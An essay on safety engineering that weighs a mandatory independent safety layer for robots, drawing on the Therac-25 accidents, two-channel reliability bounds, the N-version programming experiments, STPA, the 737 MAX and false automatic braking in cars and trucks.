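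Many ordinary robots might fail this test. If a warehouse robot's main controller can mute the protective field by reporting that it has reached a charger, a malicious controller could mute the field anywhere by sending a false report. A checker that covers only some hazards leaves the rest to the doer, as when a scanner detects people but the planner has to avoid the stairwell.

Koopman has a stake in such designs because he is an inventor on *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a patent that Carnegie Mellon University obtained. But anyone with the design documents can apply his test, so people do not need to trust him to use it.

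### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The closest thing to a controlled comparison between machines with and without an independent layer comes from cancer treatment. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the case from lawsuits and the files of US and Canadian regulators.

The Therac-20 and Therac-25 were accelerators that treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter evened out the resulting X-rays. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam. The main hazard was the strong beam coming on with the wrong equipment in place.

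Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, developed the Therac-20 from an older machine that worked without a computer. The computer only added convenience, and the companies kept the older machine's hardware protection. Independent circuits monitored the spreading of the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks guarded against unsafe operation.

AECL then designed the Therac-25 on its own, around computer control. It had software do much of what those circuits and interlocks had done, and decided not to duplicate all of them in hardware. A single programmer wrote the software over several years, starting from an earlier model's software and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager said the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then told users he meant 2,700 hours of use. By the formula above, even 2,700 hours without a dangerous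 failure would show only that such failures happened less often than about once in 900 hours.

In March 1983, AECL did a safety analysis using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AECL assumed that testing had reduced programming errors and explicitly left out any that remained. The analysis included the computer, but apparently only as hardware that might break. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number.

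AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. A normal single dose is around 200 rads, the unit then in use. The doses in the table are later estimates, and Leveson and Turner caution that nobody can determine the exact amounts.

| Date and place | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's explanation at the time |
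|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The beam could not have failed to spread |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Probably a faulty switch on the turntable |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Lower than in the later Yakima accident | No malfunction or operator error could have caused the injury |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | An overdose was impossible; perhaps an electrical fault |
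| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | A software fault, once the hospital had shown how to reproduce it |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | A second software fault |

Three of the patients died from complications of the overdose, one of whom already had terminal cancer.

In the first Tyler accident, the operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, then corrected it. The software needed about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and because of a programming error it could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed electron treatment and the turntable moved accordingly, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manuals did not explain. It also indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had learned to do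 because the machine often stopped for trivial reasons, and the beam hit him again.

AECL's engineers could not reproduce the error. After the second Tyler accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they found that the error occurred only when she typed quickly, so a slow and careful tester would never have triggered it.

The final accident at Yakima had a different cause. The software added one to a counter each time it ran its set-up routine, and it checked the turntable only when the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. An operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, and the beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position.

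The Therac-20 had the same software error that was behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the Therac-20, sometimes three times a week. The students made unusual typing mistakes and corrected them in unexpected ways. After hearing about Tyler, Borger traced the blown fuses to the same error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error injured nobody.

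The circuits had also hidden the error. Users treated the blown fuses as a nuisance for as long as the centre had owned the machine, and nobody told AECL about a software fault that would soon hurt people elsewhere. Each intervention by an independent layer provides useful evidence about the main controller, but only if someone investigates the cause.

### When the manufacturer decides

AECL had several chances to restore the missing protection. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to verify the turntable's position. Canada's radiation protection bureau asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January 1986. AECL did not install one at that time, and four of the six overdoses came after the consultant's recommendation. After the Hamilton accident, AECL had modified the switches and their software and claimed that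 this made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", although it could not establish what had gone wrong. Staff at Yakima later wrote that they had not suspected the machine in their first accident because of that claim.

Some users added their own safeguards. The Vancouver clinic installed an interlock that checked the current from the machine's electron gun, and AECL called it redundant.

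Pressure from regulators and users changed AECL's position. In February 1987, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective and said that it needed a hardware interlock on the turntable. According to an internal FDA memo, this was because the agency could not find every way the software might fail, and fixing the known errors would not show that there were no others. The final plan, in July 1987, included a circuit, independent of the software, that shut off the beam after a single pulse of excessive radiation. It also added a sensor that showed operators the turntable's exact position, and an interlock that kept the beam off when the turntable was out of place.

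The single-pulse circuit is a good example of what advocates of a mandate want. Its designers did not have to know about the typing error, the counter or any other fault still in the program, because the circuit responded to the radiation itself.

Advocates also cite this history to argue that manufacturers should not decide whether to include an independent layer. Leveson and Turner observe that companies were increasingly deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth their cost. A manufacturer that omits them saves money on every machine, while other people suffer the harm, which may take years to trace back. But one company's conduct in the 1980s cannot show how often manufacturers behave this way.

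### How far the comparison goes

Accident rates would make the comparison stronger, but calculating them requires a count of Therac-20s and their treatments. Borger's blown fuses partly make up for the missing rates, since they show that the error occurred on a Therac-20 and that the circuits stopped it. However, his machine was used for teaching, so it is unclear how many of those incidents would have involved a patient.

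The direct comparison between the two machines covers only two of the six accidents. Borger found that the Therac-20 also had the typing error, which accounts for the two accidents at Tyler. There is no comparable evidence that it had the other error investigators identified, the faulty counter, and nobody has established which errors caused the first three overdoses.

The Therac-25 differed in more than its interlocks. It produced the beam in a new way, its messages were cryptic, and its radiation detectors gave low readings when the dose was too high for them to measure. One therapist reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, enough that any operator would learn to ignore them. Leveson and Turner list the removal of hardware interlocks as one contributing factor, alongside poor software engineering, unrealistic risk assessments and the lack of a procedure for following up reported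 accidents. They still conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

A safety layer can also make a radiation machine safe just by turning off the beam. The Therac evidence therefore applies well to a fenced robot arm but poorly to a walking humanoid.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Two safety channels are better than one, but the benefit is hard to calculate because their failures may be related. Experiments with separately written programs have shown that it is not safe to assume unrelated failures, as some situations are difficult for every program. If each channel fails on one occasion in 1,000 and the failures are unrelated, both will fail together once in a million. But suppose 1% of situations are difficult, and each channel independently fails in a tenth of those and never in the others. Each channel still fails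 once in 1,000 overall, but both fail together once in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if the failures were unrelated.

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this for the case in which one channel is very simple. The problem came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody would claim that it is free of faults. It only had to meet a limit of one failure per 1,000 *demands*, the occasions on which the system has to act. The secondary system is hard-wired and needs no software. It is simple enough that it may contain no design faults.

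Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Either can bring the machine to a safe state. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one fault that could make it fail. The argument goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the machine is safe whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails every time A fails.
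3. The machine can then fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so for known values of p_A and p_B it does not affect the chance that A fails on this particular demand. The two probabilities can be multiplied.

Therefore

probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

If layer A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 (p_A) and there is a 1 in 100 chance that layer B is imperfect (p_B), the machine's chance of failing on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Difficult situations don't raise this limit, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

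The 1 in 100 is the chance that B has a relevant fault at all, not how often B fails on demand. Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that the same development process might have produced for the same task, of which one in a hundred would be imperfect.

The difference matters for a fleet of identical robots. Suppose the robots must stop for someone a million times a year. With the main controller alone, they would fail to stop 1,000 times, and the bound reduces the expected number of failures to at most 10. But every robot has the same safety layer. There is a 99% chance that the layer has no fault and the robots never fail to stop, and a 1% chance that it has a fault and they could fail as many as 1,000 times. A regulator who sees no accidents in the first year cannot be certain that the layer has no fault.

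Assessors have to judge p_B from evidence such as a precise specification of what the layer must prevent, a mechanically checked proof that the program meets it, and final tests without a single failure. One failure in those tests would refute the claim of perfection, and the developers would have to replace the channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such a number. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

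Doubt about the estimates carries over to their product. An assessor who is 95% confident in the figure for A and 90% confident in the figure for B can be only 85% confident in the product, because the doubts of 5% and 10% add up.

Littlewood and Rushby also add a term for faults that affect both channels, such as a mistaken requirement. They suggest a value of 1 in 100,000, which doubles the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. With this term included, making B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would only about halve the total.

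Perfection in this sense also doesn't cover what the sensors can detect or whether the designers chose the right thing to monitor. In 1997, a monitor on an Airbus A300 worked as its designers had specified and made an emergency worse. It treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as faulty data. American Airlines Flight 903 was stalling and did roll that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. A mandate that required only a verified layer would have allowed this monitor.

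### Updating the main controller

Aviation already lets developers concentrate their effort on the monitor to some extent. Littlewood and Rushby cite guidelines that allow a system requiring Level A, the highest level of assurance, to combine a Level A monitor with a main channel built to the less demanding Level C. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of company slides, goes further, describing plans for a standard intended to persuade the US aviation regulator to let developers keep changing a drone's complex software without recertifying the aircraft. The regulator had not accepted such a rule.

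Littlewood and Rushby's bound supports only part of that goal, because it depends on the main controller's failure rate. If an update makes the controller fail on 1 demand in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the bound for the whole machine rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Wan and colleagues' guarantee does not depend on the controller's quality, but both results apply only if the layer's assumptions still hold after the update.

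An independent layer still greatly reduces the testing required. To show by testing alone that an updated robot fails on no more than 1 demand in 100,000, the manufacturer would need about 300,000 test encounters without a failure. If the robot has an independent layer with a 99% chance of being perfect, and we ignore faults shared by both layers, the manufacturer needs to show only that the new controller fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure.

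## The case that safety depends on the whole system

Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the reconstruction of the Therac-25 accidents, draws a wider lesson from them than supporters of a mandatory layer do. *The Therac-25* (2017), her look back after thirty years, notes that the same software flaws killed people on one machine and not on the other because the hardware was different. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, including the machine, the people who run it and the organisations that build and regulate it, and that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself.

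Leveson distinguishes reliability, meaning that a part does what its designers specified, from safety, meaning that nobody gets hurt. The protective field that was 29 cm too small after a software update would have been reliable in this sense, and so was the monitor that blanked the displays of American Airlines Flight 903. Testing a safety layer against its specification cannot reveal this kind of fault, because the specification is wrong.

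Leveson also claims that almost all accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. She gives no count to support this, and the two faults investigators identified in the Therac-25 were coding mistakes. Still, those mistakes could hurt patients only because nobody had required an independent check that the machine was working correctly.

### Finding hazards when nothing is broken

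Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from the harm and works back to its causes, as a fault tree does. But AECL's fault tree for the Therac-25 looked mainly for hardware that might break, whereas STPA looks for commands that could lead to the harm, even when nothing is broken. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injured worker, and the hazards that could cause them.
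2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands to each part and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask when it would be hazardous to give it, withhold it or mistime it. These cases are the *unsafe control actions*.
4. Work out how each one could come about, including ways in which every part works as designed.

Gianpiero Negri, who heads a robotics safety centre at Amazon, applied the method to a warehouse robot in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026). The robot carries goods among people at up to 2 m/s. A neural network combines data from its laser scanner and depth camera. Its navigation controller includes a simple proximity check, which either lets the robot continue or triggers an emergency stop. Negri found nine unsafe control actions.

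| What is wrong with the command | Negri's cases |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No stop with a person inside the braking distance; no slowing within 2 m of a person; no new route when an outdated map leads into a restricted zone |
| It is late, early or too weak | A stop that comes 150 milliseconds late; a restart with a person still 0.8 m away; slowing to 1.5 m/s where the limit is 1 m/s; a late correction of the robot's estimated position |
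| It lasts too long | The robot stays stopped for an object it has misidentified, with nobody there |
| Giving it creates the hazard | The perception system reports a wrong identification with high confidence |

The misidentified object is an example of a false trip. The table includes it because Negri counts lost production as a loss, though a less serious one than an injury.

The method differs most from a search for broken parts in its fourth step. In one of Negri's scenarios, a site runs 50 robots in a system designed for 20, and the delay before a robot reacts grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds even though no component has failed. For the robot and pedestrian in the earlier braking example, the extra 158 milliseconds adds 57 cm to the distance needed to stop. Running 50 robots would break Negri's limit of 40 per zone, but that limit helps only if someone enforces it. In another scenario,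 with just eight robots and fifteen people in view, each component's delay is within specification, but together the delays add up to 116 milliseconds. Negri wants at least 95% of stop commands to arrive within 100 milliseconds.

In a third scenario, radio interference blocks an emergency stop command. The robot does not detect the loss, and the sender gets no confirmation either way. The watchdog, a timer that should catch such a loss, does not trip. Negri's remedy is for the robot to acknowledge every safety command within 10 milliseconds and for the sender to retry up to three times if no acknowledgement arrives. However, interference that outlasts all four attempts would still leave the robot moving. The gate circuit of a fenced robot cell avoids the problem because the robot can move only while a continuous current flows. A radio link can work the same way if the robot stops whenever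 a regular "all clear" signal ceases.

Some of the scenarios involve gradual change. In one, new lighting in a warehouse lowers the perception system's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. In another, workers put on yellow vests that were missing from the training data, and the robot fails to recognise them. Negri presents these as results of the analysis, not as reports of accidents.

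He then adds a safety layer, a "Runtime Safety Supervisor" that watches for unfamiliar inputs, slow responses and failing sensors, predicts where the robot is heading, and can slow or stop it. An analysis of the whole system therefore led to much the same component that advocates of a mandate want. It may be less independent than they would like, because none of its three parts is a sensor, so it has to work with data from the robot.

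The supervisor is a proposed framework with no field results. When Negri presented it, a 30-day pilot with ten robots and a six-month trial with 120 had not yet been scheduled. Some of his targets are also modest for a safety function. For example, detecting hazards in at least 98% of 50,000 test scenarios would allow up to 1,000 misses.

The analysis also gives little evidence of how an independent layer would have performed, because the robot he started from did not have one. A protective field that stops the robot for any object would stop it whatever the colour of a worker's vest. If the field relied on reaction speed or a radio command, it would still be vulnerable to a slower reaction or a lost command.

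### Do two layers fail independently?

People often argue for a second layer by multiplying failure rates. If two layers each fail 1 time in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will fail together 1 time in a million. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why regulators find this attractive. Nobody can test an aircraft long enough to observe one failure in a billion hours, but a manufacturer can test two parts separately and multiply their failure rates.

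His examples show how multiplying failure probabilities goes wrong when one cause disables every backup. In 1982, a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because each had taken in ash from the same volcano. The crew restarted them and landed safely. In 1989, an exploding engine on a United Airlines DC-10 cut all three of its hydraulic systems. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket's main guidance computer and its identical backup both shut down over a number too large for them to handle.

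Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, sorts related failures into two types. One failure can induce another, as on the DC-10, or an external cause can strike several parts at once, as the ash did. In a warehouse robot, a short circuit in the navigation computer could cut the power to the safety circuit, or dust could settle on both scanners.

It was easy to predict that Ariane's identical computers would fail together, but it is less obvious that programs written by different people should too. Engineers had proposed making software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and taking the majority answer. The method's predicted reliability depends on the versions failing independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

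Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities, nine in Virginia and eighteen in California, each write a program from the same specification to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not filter out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

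Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Knight and Leveson's reported test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 cases with two or more failures.

Their counts show that some pairs of programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed 936 times. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have been expected to fail together less than once in the million cases. Instead, program 20 failed on all 323 cases where program 8 failed, so it would have been worthless as a backup for program 8. Other pairs came close to independence. Programs 6 and 22, for example, failed together 15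 times, against an expected 11.

The faults the programs shared were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but not at the computer's limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson attribute the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. They do not blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment revealed its ambiguities. In a preliminary analysis, about half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

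One objection is that the programmers were students, not professional engineers. Knight and Leveson answer that their most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program that shared several faults with others. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. The researchers say that the result might not extend to other applications and does not make multiple versions useless, but it does mean that their independence can't be taken for granted.

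According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started to experiment with many versions of a program now that language models can write them cheaply. If one model wrote both a robot's navigation software and its safety software, the two programs might well share more mistakes than programs written by two strangers.

### What a few shared failures cost

A small share of common failures is enough to spoil the multiplication. Suppose that each layer fails with probability p on a given demand, and that a fraction β of those failures comes from a cause that disables both layers. Then

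probability that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from the shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that coincide by chance. With p at 1 in 1,000 and β at 5%, the shared cause contributes 50 failures per million demands and coincidence contributes 0.9. The total is about 51 per million, or 51 times the rate for independent layers.

Improving the system then depends mostly on reducing β. A third layer that the same cause also disables would reduce failures only from 51 to 50 per million demands, whereas cutting β from 5% to 1% would reduce them to 11. Even with 5% shared failures, the second layer is well worth having, because a single layer would fail 1,000 times per million demands. The two layers together would still fail too often to support a claim of one failure per million.

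The 5% is only an example, and β can't be looked up on a data sheet. To measure it directly, engineers would need to observe enough joint failures, which brings back the testing problem that multiplication was meant to avoid. Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which assumes that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does, is therefore safer than a guess at β.

For layers that share a camera or a learned perception model, β can be far higher than 5%. Suppose a robot's main controller fails 1,000 times per million demands, 600 times because its perception model misses a person and 400 times because it plans badly around someone it has detected. A safety layer that uses the same model's output will miss the person in those same 600 cases, so it can prevent at most the other 400 failures, however well its own program works. Using two sensors does not solve this if both feed a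 single network, as in Negri's robot, because a fault in the network affects how it processes data from both.

A second network with its own camera would help to some extent, but if the developers trained both networks on the same images, both may have had no training examples of a worker in a yellow vest. Bansal and colleagues regard duplicated computation as vulnerable to these correlated faults in learned components, and recommend giving the layers different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. A laser scanner measures distance and does not need to recognise a person, so an unfamiliar vest should not affect it. It has its own blind spots, such as glass, but the designers can choose a main controller that detects glass another way.

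Supporters of a mandatory layer can also reply that Knight and Leveson tested 27 attempts at the same difficult job. A safety layer usually has the easier job of checking whether something is in the protective field, so it doesn't face the hard cases of route planning. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence against a second layer that repeats the main controller's work, such as another neural network looking for pedestrians, and weakest against a gate switch.

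Knight and Leveson suggested borrowing a practice from hardware engineering: designers search systematically for causes that could disable several parts, then change the design to remove those causes. For a robot, this means comparing the two layers' power supplies, sensors, networks, training data and maintenance. If the same technician calibrates both layers' scanners with the same faulty tool, the layers share a cause of failure that does not appear in any circuit diagram.

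A backup part that does little work can also fail without anyone noticing. Downer recounts that in 1995 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) criticised a backup part in the Boeing 737's rudder control for this reason. A safety layer that rarely intervenes has the same weakness unless it tests itself regularly. Downer also notes that whatever switches between redundant parts is often a single part that has to work. In a Simplex design, that part is the switch between the two controllers.

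### How safeguards can backfire

The political scientist Scott Sagan goes further and argues that adding a safeguard can make a system less safe. His article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) describes three ways this can happen, in the context of proposals to put more guards at US nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long extracts.

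The first is that the extra part may cause a disaster. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40% of engine failures also destroy the other engines, for example by fire. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000 and any one engine can keep the aircraft flying, a single-engine aircraft crashes 1,000 times per million flights. With two engines the figure falls to about 800, but with three it rises to about 1,200, because more engines can catch fire. The 40% is Sagan's assumption, though he reports that Boeing used a similar analysis to choose two engines for its 777.

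The second is that people are less careful when they think someone else will catch their mistakes. Sagan notes that two machines are unaware of each other, but the engineers who train a navigation model know that a safety layer backs it up. They may accept a model they would otherwise have rejected.

The third is that people offset the added safety by taking more risk. Sagan partly explains the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger this way. A joint in its booster had two rubber seals. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second seal, but the cold stiffened both. Other investigators blamed pressure to launch or a gradual acceptance of abnormal results, so the case is not conclusive. A warehouse would take a similar risk if it raised its robots' speed or let people walk closer because the robots have scanners.

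The strength of these effects depends heavily on the assumptions, as Bunn (2004) showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*. Sagan supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is then most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. If each addition instead multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85, the force is most effective with five guards, at about 92%, and its effectiveness never collapses. Bunn reads Sagan's article as a warning, not as proof that more guards are useless, and recommends collecting data from mock attacks. Yellman, too, thinks that Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls.

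Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates the three mechanisms in a guard force. Shared failures, modeled as guards who secretly worked for the attackers, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made that decline worse. Extra risk-taking did not by itself make security fall as the force grew, but it left the system more exposed to shared failures. The simulation used no field data, so it tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, not how often the effects occur.

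The earlier figures give a rough idea of what would cancel the benefit of a robot's second safety layer. If the layer cuts failures from 1,000 to 51 per million demands, people would have to respond by creating nearly twenty times as many dangerous encounters. Alternatively, if each failure injures one person, the layer's own needless interventions would have to cause about 949 injuries over the same million demands. Most needless stops by a slow warehouse robot carry too little risk of injury to reach that total, but a false intervention in an aircraft is far more dangerous.

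### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Lion Air flight crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed about six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). All 346 people aboard the two flights died.

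Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, passed a threshold just short of a stall. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time, which was allowed because an analysis had classed the function as non-hazardous. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* adds that MCAS had no safeguard against a failure of that sensor, and that Boeing had not advised airlines to train pilots on MCAS or how to override it.

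In some respects, MCAS resembled a second safety layer. It worked alongside the pilots, compared a measurement with a limit and could move the aircraft's stabiliser without a command from them. An international panel of regulators thought it might count as stall protection, depending on how the aircraft handled without it.

In other respects, MCAS was not like a second safety layer. Boeing said its purpose was to make the MAX handle like the previous 737, not to prevent stalls. It was not there to catch a main controller's errors, it had no independent way to check whether the danger was real, and its repeated commands did not lead to a safe state. The crashes are therefore strong evidence against letting an automatic function override people based on a single sensor, but much weaker evidence against a layer that meets the conditions set by Koopman or by Littlewood and Rushby.

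But a rule that only required "an automatic protective function" would not have excluded MCAS, and in this respect the case supports Leveson's view. According to Reuters, the panel found that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents the FAA received. Classing it as non-hazardous made one sensor seem sufficient. An analyst using an STPA-style method would have asked what happens if MCAS commands the nose down when it is not too high, whether or not anyone expected the sensor to fail.

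The repair also depended on the whole aircraft. The Washington Post's *FAA gives preliminary approval on design fixes for 737 Max* (2020) describes software that compares the two sensors' readings and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ too much. Aviation Today (2020) quotes the FAA as saying that MCAS can now push the nose down only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Switching MCAS off makes sense because the pilots can fly without it. If a warehouse robot's two sensors for detecting people disagree, the safety layer should instead stay on and stop the robot.

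### What would replace a mandatory layer

If the law followed this view, it would require manufacturers to show that they control each hazard but let them choose how, whether with a second layer, a fence, a lower speed or a different task. They would have to identify the safety requirements before writing the software. Leveson thinks that writing the software first should count as malpractice. Their analysis would have to cover shared causes of failure and commands that are harmful even when every part works.

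It would also need updating when conditions change. Under Negri's proposal, for example, a drop of more than 5% in a safety measure triggers an investigation within 24 hours, so the lighting change that lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% would have triggered one. A site that went from 20 robots to 50 would have to check the reaction time again, even if the added robots were the same model.

Leveson recommends the rule on evidence used by SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. It accepts only facts that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, and excludes predicted probabilities. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before it set up SUBSAFE in 1963. In the following 54 years, it lost no submarine in the programme. At the old rate, it would have lost about 18. This record cannot show how much of the improvement came from the rule on evidence rather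 than the Navy's other changes. The rule would also exclude most of the failure probabilities that supporters of an independent layer rely on, including the estimated probability that a simple channel is perfect.

Operators would also have duties. Leveson has reviewed safety-critical systems in which an operator could turn off an alarm without leaving any sign for the next person. She wants machines to be easy to put into a safe state and hard to take out of one. A robot that flashes its lights while its protective fields are muted meets part of that demand.

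The main weakness of this approach is that it is hard to enforce. AECL also did a safety analysis, two years before the first overdose, and it did not prevent the accidents. An inspector can check in a minute whether a robot's emergency stop works, but finding a hazard missing from a long analysis takes an expert, and the manufacturer usually knows the machine better than the expert does. Leveson, however, also sees danger in rules that name specific techniques, because they go out of date, commercial interests help write them, and companies may feel they have done enough once they comply.

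She does not want manufacturers to use the whole-system view to justify removing protection. She criticises engineers who trust software so much that they remove hardware safeguards, and she wants both the software and the system around it to protect against software errors. A manufacturer that followed her advice could leave out an independent layer, but only after showing what else would stop the machine when the software was wrong.

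## The case for limiting or removing the layer

Supporters of restriction go further than Leveson and argue that the layer itself can be a hazard. It usually has less information than the main controller, so it stops the robot for dangers that aren't there. Its commands can conflict with the main controller's, and some machines are dangerous to stop. More recently, supporters have also pointed to taxis that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and to robot models trained to refuse harmful tasks.

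### Braking for nothing

Some of the best data on false trips come from automatic emergency braking in cars and trucks. The system monitors the road ahead and brakes if it predicts a collision, whether a person or software is driving. The blog Safe Self Drive explains that sensors such as radar can detect "ghost" obstacles when their signals reflect off bridges, guardrails and scraps of metal.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has investigated several manufacturers because their vehicles braked with nothing in the way. The agency believes such braking can itself increase the risk of a collision, Claims Journal (2024) reported when the Honda investigation began. The Brake Report has covered the investigations of Daimler and Volkswagen, and Accardi's *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* covers a later stage of the Honda case.

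| Vehicles | Reports of false braking | Harm reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks, 2017–2022 | 347 | 24 crashes, 13 injuries, 1 death | The Brake Report |
| Volkswagen Atlas, 2018–2019 | 264 | 2 crashes, 8 reports of injury | The Brake Report |
| Honda Insight and Passport, 2019–2023 | 412 | 3 crashes or fires and 2 injuries in the first 46 complaints | Accardi; Claims Journal |

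The Daimler investigation initially covered about 250,000 trucks, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA probes Freightliner Cascadia automatic emergency braking*, or roughly 1.4 reports per 1,000 trucks. Honda's 412 reports concern some 290,000 cars, the same rate. The true number of false activations is probably much higher, because few drivers report a brief jolt. Daimler told NHTSA that the vast majority were very short and slowed the truck by only five miles per hour. Some Honda owners complained that dealers had dismissed the braking as normal.

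A less sensitive layer has fewer false trips but misses more real hazards. Suppose a truck's braking system assesses a million situations, of which 100 are real hazards. On a sensitive setting, it catches 99 of them but also brakes in 0.1% of the harmless situations, or about 1,000 times, so more than nine in ten of its interventions are false. On a less sensitive setting, it brakes needlessly about 100 times but catches only 90 hazards.

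The stricter setting avoids 900 needless stops but misses nine more hazards. If every missed hazard ends in a crash, the stricter setting is better only if more than one needless stop in 100 also causes a crash of similar severity. That is unlikely for a warehouse robot moving at walking pace, but less so for a truck with traffic close behind it. The Daimler reports include 24 crashes for 347 vehicles, or about 7%. However, drivers are far more likely to report false braking when it ends in a crash. If ten times as many trucks had braked falsely, with no further crashes, the rate would be 0.7% and the sensitive setting would be safer. Uber made this kind of choice when it disabled a test car's emergency braking to avoid erratic driving.

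The layer's design also affects how often it trips falsely. NHTSA compared trucks of the same models and years and found that those with Wabco's OnGuard system had a significantly lower claim rate than those with Daimler's Detroit Assurance. This suggests that Daimler could have reduced false trips by changing the system rather than removing it, although claim rates do not show whether OnGuard misses more real hazards. Wan and colleagues' theorem on poor sensing implies that any given sensor limits how far such improvements can go.

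Removing the layer would not end needless braking, because main controllers also make perception errors. NHTSA has closed an investigation into Teslas that braked for no reason, and according to The Brake Report, the complaints were mainly about Autopilot, Full Self-Driving and cruise control. The agency distinguished these systems from automatic emergency braking.

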